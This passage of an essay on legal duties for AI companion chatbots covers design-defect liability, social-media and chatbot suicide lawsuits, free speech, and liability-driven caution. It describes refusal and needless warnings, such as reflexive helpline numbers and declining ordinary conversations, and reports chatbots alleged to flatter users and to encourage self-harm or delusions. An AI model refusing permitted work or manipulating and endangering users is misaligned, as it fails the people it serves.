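An agent needs much stronger grounds to refuse a request, such as those Feinberg required before stopping the man with the arsenic. If it refused to order Ruth a second bottle of wine, it would be substituting its provider's tastes for hers.

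The agent should also keep Ruth company if she asks. The hardest request is "always take my side". The agent could listen kindly and leave out criticism she hasn't asked for, but it shouldn't tell her that her sister was in the wrong when it has no way of knowing. Ruth might call that disloyal, but she shouldn't be able to waive this duty, just as a financial client can't waive her adviser's duty to recommend only what suits her.

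### Suing over a design

A regulator can enforce these duties before anyone is seriously hurt. Otherwise, injured users have to sue, and they could claim that the product's design was defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the user proves that the design injured her, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. A provider could defend a companion app's warmth by pointing to millions of contented customers. It would have more trouble defending messages that guilt people into staying, because other companion apps work without them.

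The first of thousands of related lawsuits over social media addiction reached a verdict in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The judge had dismissed the product-liability claims but allowed the negligence claims, so the jury considered whether the companies had been careless. It found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn users, and held Meta 70% responsible. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

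Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than the videos and posts themselves. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. It gives a chatbot company much less protection, because the company's own model writes the text.

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficult childhood had caused her problems. But Californian law required only that the companies' negligence be a "substantial factor" in her harm, so the jury could find them liable while accepting that she'd had other troubles. That test is easier for claimants to meet than the one applied to Calvert, the gambler whose claim failed because he would have ruined himself elsewhere. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, though, and they may decide differently when a claimant's childhood was different.

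A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case about children's safety on its platforms. The state asked for a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so it didn't have to trace the harm to each child, just as a regulator doesn't when it imposes a fine.

If Ruth sued by herself, the provider would argue that she knew the agent was agreeable and accepted the risk. Depending on the court, this modern form of the *volenti* defence could defeat her claim or reduce her damages, though someone who began at six would largely avoid it. But people can accept only risks they understand, so if the provider kept secret its internal findings about isolation among nightly users, Ruth hadn't accepted that risk. The defence therefore gives companies a reason to publish what they know, although some would prefer not to investigate.

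Ruth would also need an injury that the law recognises. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A court may presume that a defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Damage to psychological health counts only if it is medically recognised. Neither Ruth's weaker friendship with her sister nor the money she spent on coats would qualify.

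### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to a Character.AI character and died by suicide in 2024. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida court. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words because users have a right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did families in several other cases, so no appeal court ruled on either question in Garcia's case.

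The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him and encouraged his final plan, according to the European Policy Centre's summary of their complaint. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards. At least seven more suicide-related suits followed.

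In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams also sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. She wasn't the user, so nobody can say she accepted the chatbot's risks.

The free speech question matters more for a duty of care than for a duty of loyalty. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, a law against flattery would penalise a company for the opinions in those answers, and American courts would be very sceptical of it. A loyalty rule against secret commissions would restrict a transaction instead. Balkin designed his proposal partly with the speech problem in mind. A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can't plead free speech, because their relationship limits what he may do with what she told him. It is much less certain that this reasoning would also apply to a lawyer who tells a client she is always right.

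### Vague duties and nervous companies

A general duty would cover behaviour that no legislator has named, such as a remark that encourages daily use in the way a banned streak counter would. This flexibility is the main attraction of a standard over a specific rule, and it is more valuable when agents can improvise.

With a flexible duty, companies can't be sure what to do. The Ninth Circuit found "best interests" too vague when a company had to apply it to every child at once, and adults disagree even more about what is good for them. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and promising not to penalise companies that follow them. But companies will then treat the examples as a checklist, and the duty will lose some of its flexibility.

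Fear of lawsuits can also make products worse. Suppose a comforting reply is worth £1 to Ruth but earns her provider only 1p, and that if it goes badly wrong it does £5 million of harm, for which the provider must pay. If everyone's interests count, the agent should comfort her unless the chance of disaster is above about one in five million. The provider would withhold the reply if the chance were above one in 500 million, so it would withhold many replies that were worth giving. The risk of losing customers over refusals would push it back towards comforting them, though the loneliest users have the fewest alternatives and so are less able to leave.

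Doctors behave somewhat like this. Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found that when states limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% without a noticeable rise in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had evidently protected the doctor more than the patient. A chatbot provider can protect itself in a similar way, at no cost, by having the chatbot give a helpline number whenever a user mentions sadness.

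Companies can also withdraw a service altogether. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while facing lawsuits. That may well have been right for children, but if a broad duty led general assistants to refuse every adult who wanted to talk about a quarrel, Ruth would lose something she values.

Legislators could limit this by making some duties stricter than others. A duty not to profit secretly at Ruth's expense can be strict, because a provider can comply without making its agent refuse anything. A duty to prevent harm should be narrower, and apply to serious injuries that the provider's own evidence made foreseeable. For milder effects, such as a user gradually growing distant from a sister, a regulator could do what the FCA does and require the provider to measure outcomes and respond to them, without letting every disappointed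 user sue. The provider would then have to justify how it treats its nightly users as a group, but its agent could still answer Ruth without a legal review of each reply.
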